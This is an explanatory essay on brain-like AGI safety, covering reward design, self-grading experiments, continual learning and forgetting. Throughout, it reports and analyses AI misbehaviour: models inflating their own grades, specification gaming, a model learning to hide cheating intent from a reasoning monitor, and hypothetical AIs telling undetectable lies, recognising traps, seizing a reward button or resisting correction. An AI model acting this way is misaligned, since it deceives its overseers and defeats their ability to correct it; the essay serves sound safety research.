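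They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. They scored the summaries by overlap with a reference text, and these results varied greatly with the reward.

| Condition | Reward | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No self-grading | An outside score | Reward and quality both about 0.20 (Llama) |
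| Self-grading without consequences | An outside score | The model's grades were about 0.55 too high |
| Self-grading for reward | The model's own grade | Reward about 0.95, quality about 0.05 |

When models' grades for their own summaries determined their reward, those grades were about 0.92 too high. More than half of that was overconfidence, since the models also overrated their summaries when the grades did not affect their reward. The remaining 0.37 or so is the effect of letting the model control its reward. For film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

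This supports Byrnes's argument, though only for two small models and a very simple way of cheating. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether a company releases it.

### Judges that learn first and then stop

Protecting the judge is not unique to brains or brain-like designs, since developers of language models often do it already. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to get high scores from it. The reward model is the judge here, and although it is a learned network, the language model's updates can't change it.

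A frozen judge can still reward the wrong behavior. Chen and Macosko recall an AI trained on a boat-racing game that discovered it could score more by circling endlessly and collecting power-ups than by winning the race. It did this without changing the scoring rule. Brains have the same weakness. Chen and Macosko mention processed sugar, addictive drugs and social media, which satisfy innate drives without the benefits those drives evolved to secure.

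Africa and Ting distinguish between a reward function that measures the wrong thing, which better specification can fix, and tampering, which engineers have to prevent by building the system so the agent can't control the measurement. The two-subsystem design helps prevent tampering inside the system, but an agent that can act in the world might still tamper with its sensors. The design also does nothing to ensure that the rule in the steering subsystem is good.

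### How developers train a language model in 2026

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, is a clear example of end-to-end training on a fixed objective. It uses a huge amount of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The error is −log p for the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69, and if it gave it 0.9, the error is 0.11.

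The stages after it are more complicated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes them for two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters:

1. The developers train separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding. Each one first undergoes some fine-tuning (further training on material from its area), then reinforcement learning with rewards designed for that area.
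2. If an answer is easy to check, the reward can come from a simple rule or a software test. If it isn't, a judge scores the answer with the help of a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain.
3. Penalties for length teach some specialists to reason briefly and others to reason at length.
4. A final model learns from more than ten of these specialists. It writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to those of the relevant specialist.

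The last step minimizes

w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

where Dᵢ measures how far the final model's probabilities are from those of specialist i, and wᵢ is the weight that the developers give that specialist. Because the final model learns by imitating its teachers, rewards influence it only indirectly at this stage.

Each stage may adjust a whole network toward one objective, but the objective changes between stages. "End-to-end training on a fixed objective" therefore describes only part of how such a model learns, and the contrast with the two-subsystem design is less sharp than the phrase suggests. DeepSeek's specialists even learn from separate signals, as the parts of the brain do in Byrnes's model. But DeepSeek divides its specialists by subject and level of effort and then merges them into a single network, while the parts in Byrnes's model stay separate and have different jobs, such as predicting,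 judging and choosing.

The judge in step 2 is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's argument. DeepSeek has replaced its separate reward model, which output a single score, with the language model itself, and reinforcement learning trains that model both to answer and to judge. If sharing a network were enough to cause wireheading, the scores should rise to the maximum and become worthless. But DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust and says it needs few human annotations.

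The most likely explanation is that training rewards the judge for accuracy, such as agreeing with the annotations, rather than for giving high scores. DeepSeek gives little detail about this, and its assessment of its own method isn't an independent test. But AlphaZero works in a similar way. One network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and training adjusts both outputs together. The network doesn't learn to predict a win in every position, because training penalizes estimates that differ from the game's actual result, and penalizes confident wrong predictions more.

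Africa and Ting's experiment supports the same conclusion. One network wrote and graded the answers in both self-grading conditions, but cheating for reward appeared only when the grade was the reward. Byrnes's argument is therefore right about the update rule, but it doesn't show that the judge and the planner need separate networks. Separate networks are still safer, because a change that improves a shared network's answers might also make it grade answers like its own more leniently.

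### The designs side by side

| System | Source of the objective | What training updates | What the reward can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and MuZero | The rules or score of a game | The whole network, which in MuZero includes a learned model of the game | The result or score |
| Language model, pretraining | Text, mostly written by people | The whole network | There is no reward, only an error for each token |
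| Language model, reinforcement learning | Human preferences, rubrics, and checks on answers | The language model, and sometimes the judge as well | The answer, and sometimes the written reasoning or its length |
| Two-subsystem design | The genome, or engineers | The world model, critic, assessors and actor, by different signals, but never the reward function | The body, the steering subsystem's own senses, and assessors' predictions based on the current thought |

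The biggest contrast is in the last column. A length penalty depends on a language model's reasoning only through the text the model writes out. A thought assessor takes activity inside the learner as input, including thoughts that never lead to action. Engineers could connect similar assessors to a language model, so this difference reflects common practice, not a limit of language models.

### Whether today's models lack opposing drives

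Chen and Macosko compare today's language models to a very large learning subsystem without much of a steering subsystem. In their account, developers impose alignment (giving the AI the goals they intend) after the network has learned most of what it knows. They add that RLHF often lowers scores on some tests of ability, even as people rate the model as more useful and safer. Evolution, by contrast, gave animals many drives that keep each other in check. They suggest that AI may be hard to align because it lacks such a rich set of objectives.

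The two-subsystem model is right about the order of events. From the beginning, an infant's drives influence what it looks at and learns, while a language model usually gets its first reward after pretraining. But the claim that current training lacks opposing objectives is too strong, because a reward for correct answers and a penalty for length pull in opposite directions.

Suppose the reward is the chance of a correct answer minus λ for every thousand words of reasoning. A long attempt uses 10,000 words and is right 90% of the time, and a short one uses 2,000 words and is right 80% of the time.

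| Penalty λ | Long attempt | Short attempt | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.79 | The long attempt |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | The short attempt |

Rubrics can add many more terms, such as accuracy, politeness and refusing dangerous requests. Current training mostly lacks a balance that shifts from moment to moment, as hunger and fear do in an animal. The developers choose λ for each specialist in advance, and after release the model's weights are normally frozen, so rewards no longer change them.

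It's also unclear whether more drives would make an AI safer. People have the full set of human drives, and some are still cruel or reckless. Opposing drives might stop an agent from pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences, but the benefit would depend on what the drives were and how they combined. Chen and Macosko offer an interesting hypothesis, but no experiment comparing AIs that have few drives with AIs that have many.

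### The bitter lesson

Another objection is that the design relies too much on the brain. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes how enthusiasm for brain-inspired AI rose and fell. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program drew on research on dopamine and on how the hippocampus replays memories. By around 2020, many researchers had accepted Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods beat hand-crafted ones. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, owes little to the brain, and it improved predictably as developers made it larger.

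On this view, a list of innate drives, hundreds of assessors and rules for combining them are the kind of hand-crafting that has been outperformed before. Engineers would spend years on this work, and someone with a simpler method and more computers would overtake them.

Marblestone replies that researchers have hardly explored training signals, but simple ones might be enough. A stronger answer is that the bitter lesson is about how a system finds solutions, while the reward function defines what counts as a solution. AlphaZero fits the lesson, but people still had to specify that checkmate wins.

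The objection is stronger against the other hand-built parts. A drive to attend to speech, for example, helps a system learn but doesn't define its final goal, so a larger model with more data might not need it. Even judging is less hand-crafted than it was, since DeepSeek's judge relies on the model's own reasoning and needs few human annotations. But developers still write the rubrics and choose the rewards for each specialist. In *DeepSeek-V4*, merging the specialists replaced an earlier stage that mixed several kinds of reinforcement learning, so at least one leading developer found that more structure worked better than training on everything at once.

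### What Byrnes said language models can't do

Byrnes thinks the general methods behind language models will not lead to AGI. In January 2026, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he made three claims about the models of that time:

- They fell far short of being able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.
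- They couldn't invent language unless their training data already contained it. Even billions of them, running for thousands of years, couldn't develop science and a modern economy from nothing, as humans did.
- They couldn't really work things out beyond what humans already know, in the way that human societies can.

Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation. A model that learns to predict the next word can immediately write it, whereas a person who learns to predict what a violinist will play still has to practice the violin, and needs a reason to do so. He thinks imitation helps explain both why language models mostly follow instructions sensibly and why they can't go far beyond the people they imitate.

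Models have improved since then, but the usual measurements provide little evidence about Byrnes's claims. *DeepSeek-V4*, from June 2026, compares the larger new model with the company's previous one, both before the later stages of training. The score rose from 28.3 to 55.2 on a test of short factual questions and from 40.2 to 51.5 on a test with long documents, but fell from 63.9 to 59.2 on one of the coding tests. Byrnes would call most of this "book smarts", which he distinguishes from carrying out a long project alone.

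His claim about going beyond human knowledge is the most open to challenge from newer results, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can reward a solution that nobody has written before. AlphaZero surpassed human players this way without imitating them. A language model's discovery of something new in mathematics counts against a strict version of the claim, but less against the idea that models couldn't build a science by themselves, since people usually choose the problems and provide a way to check the answers.

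Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if large language models turn out to be enough, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. That seems to concede slightly too much, because developers who use a model to grade another model, or itself, still have to keep the grader from learning to give undeserved high marks.

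## Learning that never stops

Developers normally stop changing a language model's parameters when they release it, but a brain keeps changing throughout life. An adult who learns a new job uses the same cortex and striatum that learned to make sense of the world in infancy. Many researchers call this lifelong or continual learning, but Sutton thinks the label is redundant. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

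### Three things people call learning after release

Suppose an AI assistant works in an office, and someone tells it that Maria now approves the invoices instead of Tom. It could retain this in three ways:

- It could keep the message in its context, the text that it processes along with each new request. It loses the information once the message drops out of the context.
- It could write a note to an external memory, such as a database, and look it up later.
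- It could change its parameters, so that it expects Maria's name on an invoice without reading a note.

Only the last of these changes the network itself, but the names of products and methods can be misleading. The "continuum memory" in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) is a store of earlier prompts and responses. At one setting, the system found a usable stored answer for 47.7% of 310 test prompts, while the language model's weights stayed the same. The paper takes the term from Google researchers, who use it for parts of a network whose weights do change.

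The two-subsystem design requires changes to the parameters because the world model, the critic and the thought assessors learn through those changes. If the parameters were frozen, the steering subsystem could still send error signals, but they would have no effect. In the earlier example of a child who gets shots at a clinic, freezing the parameters after the first visit would leave the child as afraid of the nurse as of the needle, no matter how many painless visits followed.

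Byrnes argues that lifelong learning also saves engineers from solving the same problem twice. Suppose an AI has learned that demand curves usually slope down, which suggests that a minimum wage reduces employment. It then reads that many studies find no such effect, and has to work out how both could be true. A language model that does this during training changes its weights, but after release it can only change its temporary activity. A brain-like AGI would use the same process before and after release.

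A commenter objected that brains also seem to have two ways of remembering. People who have taken Rohypnol, a sedative that blocks lasting memories, can apparently still remember a name for a couple of minutes. Byrnes suggested that the drug might only stop new changes in the brain's connections from becoming permanent. A brain-like AGI would therefore probably have a short-term memory as well, but it would still need lasting changes for anything it would build on later.

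### New learning that overwrites the old

If engineers simply leave training switched on, new learning can erase old learning, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly illustrate it with a memory test in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). People memorize a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as "locomotive" and "banana". By the time they stop improving on the second list, they still remember more than half of the first. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a neural network a similar task in 1989, it forgot virtually all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

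This happens because both tasks use some of the same weights. Suppose a tiny network has to learn which birds can fly. Its score is b + r for a robin and b + p for a penguin, where b is a weight for birds in general, and r and p are weights for the two species. The correct score is +1 for a bird that flies and −1 for one that doesn't. All three weights start at 0, and each error changes both weights in that bird's score by the same amount.

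| Training | b (bird) | r (robin) | p (penguin) | Robin's score | Penguin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Then penguins only | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Both, in alternation | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

After training on robins, the network predicts that penguins probably fly too, which is reasonable for an unfamiliar bird. Correcting this means changing the penguin's score by −1.5. Half of that change falls on b, the weight both birds share, so the robin's score drops to 0.25. If training alternates between the two birds in small steps, the network reaches weights that suit both.

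Removing the shared weight would prevent the forgetting, but then the network could learn nothing about penguins from robins. McClelland and colleagues note that larger networks face the same trade-off. They also taught facts about penguins to a network already trained on several plants and animals. When they trained it on penguins alone, it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and can't fly. When they mixed the new facts with the old ones, it learned more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

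### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain gets the benefits of mixing by using two learning systems:

1. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly by changing its own connections.
2. Later, for example during sleep, it replays the experience to the cortex.
3. Each replay changes the connections in the cortex only slightly.
4. Other memories and new experiences come between the replays, so the cortex can fit the new knowledge in without losing the old.

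This would explain why damage to the hippocampus affects recent memories most. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could hardly form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but seemed to keep much older ones. In two studies, rats that lost the hippocampal system within a day of an experience later performed at chance. Rats that kept it longer did much better, so something about the memory must have changed in the meantime.

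Recordings from rats had also shown that hippocampal cells that fired together during exploration tended to fire together again during sleep. But in 1995 there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus passed these patterns on to the cortex. Later studies found that bursts of replay in the hippocampus coincide with particular rhythms in the sleeping cortex. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that replay causes learning in the cortex.

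Byrnes accepts that the hippocampus learns from single events and that most of the cortex needs repetition, but he doubts that memories ever leave the hippocampus. In his view, the hippocampus might remember a particular bear jumping on a particular day, while the cortex learns that bears can jump. Both accounts would lead an engineer to much the same design, in which a fast store repeatedly replays past experiences to a slow learner.

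### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Replay can protect old knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that a network can keep learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard networks gradually become worse at learning.

Researchers gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. With 1,000 kinds of picture, they could make about half a million pairs. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was losing its ability to learn.

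The network reached 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates it did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier preprint of the work, reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, a larger network learned to recognize 100 kinds of picture, adding five kinds at a time. Its earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same pictures, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. The researchers had kept all the old pictures in its training, so even perfect replay would not have prevented the loss.

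They also used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its surroundings stayed the same. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt.

Many units in these networks had gone dormant. For example, a unit might output max(0, wx + b), where the input x is between 0 and 1. If w is 1 and b is 0, the unit responds to any input above 0. But if training on earlier tasks lowers b to −1.5, even the largest input gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the output is always 0. Slightly changing w or b doesn't change the output, so gradient descent leaves both as they are, and the unit stays dormant unless its inputs change.

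Dohare and colleagues fixed this with a method they call continual backpropagation. It keeps a running estimate, u, of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where h is the unit's output and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights on its outgoing connections. Every so often, the method picks the unit with the lowest u, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0. The reset unit can then learn something new, and because it starts with no influence on the next layer, it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the test with 100 kinds of picture, the method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and this eliminated the loss of plasticity. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps of the experiment.

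These results are strong evidence that standard training can fail if it goes on long enough, and that the problem isn't inherent in neural networks. They give less indication of how soon a large language model would have this problem. In a further test with handwritten digits, bigger networks lost less plasticity but still lost some. A systematic study of language models would have been far too expensive. Researchers are still investigating the causes. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), a follow-up, describes two contrasting types of loss, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several competing explanations.

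### Continual learning in current AI

In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo at DeepMind, published an essay about what they call the era of experience. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* reports that they expect AI agents to learn from one long stream of their own experience instead of from short, disconnected episodes. They think data from this experience will eventually matter far more than data from humans. The essay describes a research program, not a working system. Sutton and Silver believe today's technology is a good enough foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms, and Sutton's own work on plasticity shows how much that choice matters.

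Google's attempt is more concrete. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's language models to people with amnesia like HM's, who remember the distant past and the last few moments but can't form new long-term memories. In their analysis, a transformer updates at two extreme speeds. Its attention layers respond to every new token, while the layers that store most of its long-term knowledge never change after training.

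Behrouz and colleagues' model, Hope, adds intermediate update speeds. For example, one block of weights might update every hundred tokens and another every ten thousand. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones keep information longer, so the model can partly recover knowledge that a fast block has lost. Hope also learns how to modify its own update rule. The researchers tested it on learning a new language, adding new categories and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and they call the results promising. They aim to imitate the brain's rapid stabilization of new memories, and leave aside the replay during sleep that is central to McClelland's account.

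The paper is more critical of earlier attempts to let language models update themselves, citing drawbacks such as heavy computing requirements, dependence on external components, poor generalization and catastrophic forgetting.

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that no current AI can learn fully continuously, because its store of knowledge is fixed after training. This was still a fair description of language models in December 2025, when Behrouz and colleagues called them "largely static" after release, but it is too strong for AI as a whole. The walking robot with continual backpropagation never stopped learning during its experiment, and some recommendation systems regularly adjust their parameters to what people click on. Each of these systems learns one narrow task, though, while a brain-like AGI would have to keep acquiring new skills and concepts of every kind. Users can find it hard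 to tell whether a company's assistant has changed its weights or just looked up a note.

### Why a test before release may not stay true

Engineers who test a system with fixed weights are testing the same network that people will use, but if the system keeps learning, they are testing only its starting point. Byrnes compares this to a new president who sincerely wants to serve the public and worries about becoming corrupt. The president can give an honest accountant access to the bank accounts and meet regularly with a trustworthy friend, but has no reliable way to control what a future self will want. Similarly, an AGI might sincerely be trying to be ethical today, but nobody could be sure that it would still be trying in six months.

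Its behavior could change even if every new thing it learned was true. Suppose engineers give a sales assistant a fixed rule that scores each plan as

0.5s − u

where s is the predicted chance of a sale and u is the predicted chance that the customer gets upset. Thought assessors supply both predictions. Before release, the assistant considers a misleading advertisement and predicts s = 1 and u = 1. The score is −0.5, so it rejects the idea and passes the test. After some months at work, it has learned that customers rarely find out, and now predicts u = 0.2. The score is +0.3, and it runs the advertisement.

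The assistant may still be averse to upsetting customers. But if misleading them keeps leading to sales and rarely to complaints, the critic will learn to assign a positive value to the thought of misleading someone. The assistant might then do it without considering the consequences, much as a person walks out of habit to the candy shelf without thinking of candy.

An AI's goals could also shift because its concepts change. An assessor for deception, like the gosling's assessor for its mother, might become less accurate as the world model changes, and might fail to detect a new kind of deception the AI has invented.

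Copying a system that keeps learning adds to the work of testing it. Byrnes imagines duplicating a skilled adult a thousand times and sending each copy to a different job. The copies would start out identical, but each would learn from its own job, so a test of one would gradually become less informative about the others.

Inspecting the network directly runs into the same difficulty. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes asks whether engineers would have to keep pausing an AGI to reanalyze its changing world model and desires. If they did, he expects a more careless company would let its own AGI run at full speed and overtake them.

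### Checkpoints, freezing and repeated tests

Engineers have options that a president's friends don't, because they can save, copy and restore a network. Each option has a cost.

| Safeguard | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep saved checkpoints | Engineers can go back to an earlier version | The AI loses what it has learned since, and any harm it has done remains |
| Let an earlier version veto the later one's plans | A judge with the original goals | The later version might trick it, or might have become wiser than its judge |
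| Freeze the weights between tested updates | The tested version is the one in use | The AI can't learn lasting new skills on the job until the next update |
| Repeat the tests while it learns | Engineers may notice a change | Every copy needs its own tests, which soon go out of date |

Byrnes considers the veto reasonable, perhaps even good, but not a complete solution. Tests would have to be frequent, because he expects brain-like AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. If tests were a month apart, an AGI could do as much thinking between them as a person does in ten months to just over eight years.

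Freezing the weights between updates looks like the most practical compromise. A company could collect experience from all copies of its model, train one central version on it, test that version and replace every copy. This would keep the copies identical, and it resembles how developers already release new models. But an assistant in a hospital would have to wait for the next update before it could truly learn the hospital's routines, while a competitor's assistant with continuously updated weights might learn them sooner.

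The company could let the frozen assistant keep notes in the meantime, but notes can change behavior too. In the advertising example, a note that customers rarely find out could lower u just as a change in the weights did. Byrnes makes a similar point about any alternative to lifelong learning that has much the same effect. If a system can make new discoveries and act on them, its makers face much the same uncertainty about what it will do later. Even if Byrnes is right, freezing the weights is still useful because it limits how the system can change, and people can usually read notes more easily than weights, provided the AI writes them honestly.

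### What a fixed steering subsystem keeps constant

If the steering subsystem never changes, the reward rule stays the same, as do any built-in reactions and the choice of which signal each assessor learns to predict, but the AI's judgments can still change as it learns. In the advertising example, the rule 0.5s − u led to opposite judgments before and after the assistant learned more about its customers.

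A fixed rule can correct some kinds of drift. If the assistant wrongly came to believe that customers never get upset, real complaints would produce errors and push u back up, but only if they reached the steering subsystem. Here, though, the assistant's low estimate of u was accurate, so there was no error to correct. The fault was in the rule, which penalized upsetting customers but not deceiving them. Lifelong learning gives an AI more time to discover such gaps, and they remain permanently if nobody can change the rule.

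The engineers could keep the right to revise the reward rule, but an AI that plans ahead might try to stop them for the same reason that the coffee-fetching robot switched off its microphone. They therefore need a rule that either works for as long as the system runs, including in situations they never tested, or gives the AI no reason to resist correction.

Experience changes some of an animal's steering circuits too, so animals don't show that a fixed rule is enough to keep goals stable. People also have broadly similar innate drives, yet they grow up with different loyalties and moral beliefs, and some change them in middle age.

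## Designing reward signals that are not copied from humans

Engineers could copy the drives behind human compassion if somebody figured out how they work, but they could also reward an AI for profit, user ratings or anything else they can measure. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Yet a small change to the reward can reverse what an AI learns to do. If AlphaZero's programmers had swapped the +1 for winning and the −1 for losing, the same program would have become very good at losing.

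### Two ways a reward can fail

One of the drives Byrnes invented rewards an AI for a rising bank balance. The owners of such an AI might want it to run an honest, profitable business.

If an AI is rewarded whenever a business's bank balance rises, it can get a reward by borrowing $1 million, although the loan makes the business no richer. The reward function then rewards something its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this specification gaming, reward hacking or outer misalignment.

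The AI judges its plans by its learned values, which can also differ from the reward. If the balance rose during training whenever customers placed orders, the critic may come to value the orders themselves. The AI might then sell a product for $10 that costs $12 to make. Each sale lowers the balance by $2, but the AI keeps selling until the losses correct its critic. Researchers call this mismatch goal misgeneralization or inner misalignment.

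Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the second failure in 2022 with the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their innate reward function would score the drug as good. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function. This makes sense from the person's point of view, but an engineer wouldn't want an AI to edit its reward function to suit the values it already has.

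For now, engineers deal with both failures by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes predicts that this will work well and make companies a lot of money until an AI plans well enough to expect the correction and hide its intentions. Correcting the critic afterward also doesn't help if the AI's first bad plan is to copy itself onto the internet.

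### Rewarding behavior or thoughts

The owners could penalize the AI whenever they catch it lying to a customer. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, as nearly all existing ones do. He argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that under such a function, a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught.

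Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for a lie that nobody notices and a penalty of 5 for a lie that somebody notices. If its owners catch half of all lies, the average reward for a lie is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, and the AI learns not to lie. Later it learns to distinguish risky lies from safe ones. The owners catch 90% of risky lies, so the average reward for a risky lie is 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4. They catch only 5% of safe lies, so the average reward for a safe lie is 0.95 − 0.25 = +0.7. The AI therefore avoids risky lies and tells safe ones. A penalty above 19 would deter the safe lies too, but no penalty would deter a lie that is never detected.

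The owners could also set traps by offering the AI fake opportunities to cheat and punishing it for taking them. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the AI wants. A prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to leave, and he would go if a riot left the gate open and the guards dead. Similarly, the AI would learn to recognize traps.

Byrnes argues that learners easily acquire exceptions that increase their reward, as when a program playing Pac-Man learns to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. This is his reply to people who hope that training will favor "don't lie" over "don't lie unless nobody will notice" because it is the simpler rule. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested a reward function that becomes smarter along with the agent, perhaps with AI assistants doing the monitoring. Byrnes concedes that this might keep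 the AI from getting very far with its deception, but he expects the AI would still want to deceive people whenever it could get away with it. His argument is about what the AI wants and doesn't show that good monitoring would fail to keep people safe.

The most obvious evidence against him is that chatbots trained on human feedback don't seem to plot to seize power. He answers that chatbots owe most of their abilities to imitation, that developers limit how far feedback can change them, and that the feedback usually comes right after each answer. He also notes that models trained with rewards on checkable tasks have often lied and cheated. His explanation is plausible, but it means that experience with chatbots can't yet settle the question for an agent that learns mostly from reward.

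An alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would know, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant. If engineers could detect the thought "I'm deceiving this customer", they could penalize it even when the deception would succeed. But reading thoughts isn't enough by itself to align an AI. A curiosity reward also depends on what the agent knows and expects, and Byrnes thinks it makes alignment harder.

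Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a serious objection in 2022, which Zvi Mowshowitz repeated in 2025. They argued that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts also trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found something like this in 2025. When they penalized a language model for writing down its intention to cheat on coding tasks, heavy training taught it to hide the intention and keep cheating. However, they monitored the model's written reasoning, not its internal activity.

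Byrnes agrees with the objection for language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that a brain-like AI could avoid the most obvious version of the problem. The detector would read the world model, but the reward would mainly train the critic, so no update would directly train the world model to disguise a deceptive thought.

A week later he added a correction, that if the AI happens to think of a deception the detector misses, the reward will teach it to repeat that deception. The separation removes one cause of hidden thoughts, but an AI that is good at inventing plans will probably still come across many such thoughts by chance. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends studying such methods but acknowledges the worry that companies could ruin the tools they need to check their models.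 Nobody seems to have tested Byrnes's version on an agent that learns its beliefs and desires separately.

### A person with a button

The owners could stop rewarding the bank balance and have a person press a button when the AI has done well. Byrnes describes how to do this in *Reward button alignment* (2025):

1. Let the AI learn about the world first, for example from videos.
2. Turn off its other drives, or make them much weaker than the button.
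3. Press the button a few times while the AI watches, so its critic learns to value the press. Byrnes compares this to getting an animal addicted to a drug.
4. Tell the AI what it has to do for the next press, and always keep the promise.

In his example, the owner gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if it turns this into $1 billion. The owner withdraws the money and waits a year before pressing, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or dishonest. A loan or a hacked bank account would no longer earn a reward, as long as somebody noticed it.

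Byrnes thinks a reward button would get a lot of useful work out of an AI but still calls it a terrible plan. The AI would care only about the button, so it would have good reason to deceive the owner, threaten the owner's family or seize the button once it could. It might also want to get rid of anyone who could switch the button off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a more secure version in *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI would want secret codes that its owners hand out one at a time and can quickly destroy. The first code would give it 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. Suppose cooperating carries a 1% risk of losing each code, while rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing the next one. Cooperating is then worth about 0.99. Rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.98, even if it secures every later code, so the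 AI cooperates. But if the AI trusts its owners so little that it sees a 5% risk in cooperating, rebelling looks better. Byrnes adds that engineers can't simply give an AI a goal that values the codes in exactly this way, and could at most train it to want them.

We could also ask the AI for a better way to align AIs, and press the reward button if the answer is good. Byrnes says this isn't crazy, but people already disagree about which alignment plans would work, so the AI might be rewarded for a plan that is merely convincing. Having a second copy of the AI criticize the plan might help, but both copies would gain from working together to take over the buttons.

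### Several drives with diminishing returns

The business AI could have two rewards instead of one, one for profit (a) and one for satisfied customers (b). How the engineers combine them makes a big difference. Suppose the AI has ten hours, and each hour can produce either 2 units of profit or 1 unit of satisfaction.

| Hours on profit | Hours on customers | a | b | a + b | log(a) + log(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
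| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −∞ |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 3.91 |

If the reward is a + b, where a is profit and b is benefit to customers, the AI spends all its time on profit, because each hour spent there adds more to the reward. If the reward is log(a) + log(b), it divides its time equally. Each doubling of a adds the same amount, about 0.69, so each extra unit of profit adds less than the last, while neglecting customers lowers the reward sharply. Even if profit were a hundred times easier to produce, the best division would still be five hours each.

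This would stop an AI from sacrificing everything to one goal, but it wouldn't stop cheating, because the logarithm only balances the AI's sensor readings. Suppose the AI could tamper with the customer survey in one hour and raise b to 1,000. It could spend the other nine hours on profit, for a total of log(18) + log(1,000) = 9.8. Capping b at 5 doesn't solve the problem, because tampering would still free four hours for profit and bring the total to 4.5.

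A commenter on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) makes a much stronger claim for diminishing returns. The proposal, which draws on work by the philosopher William MacAskill, is to give the AI the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the amount of whatever it values and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. Say w is money in millions of dollars and α is 1. A guaranteed $2 million is worth 0.86, while an 80% chance of owning the whole world is worth only 0.80, so the AI would rather work for its pay than rebel.

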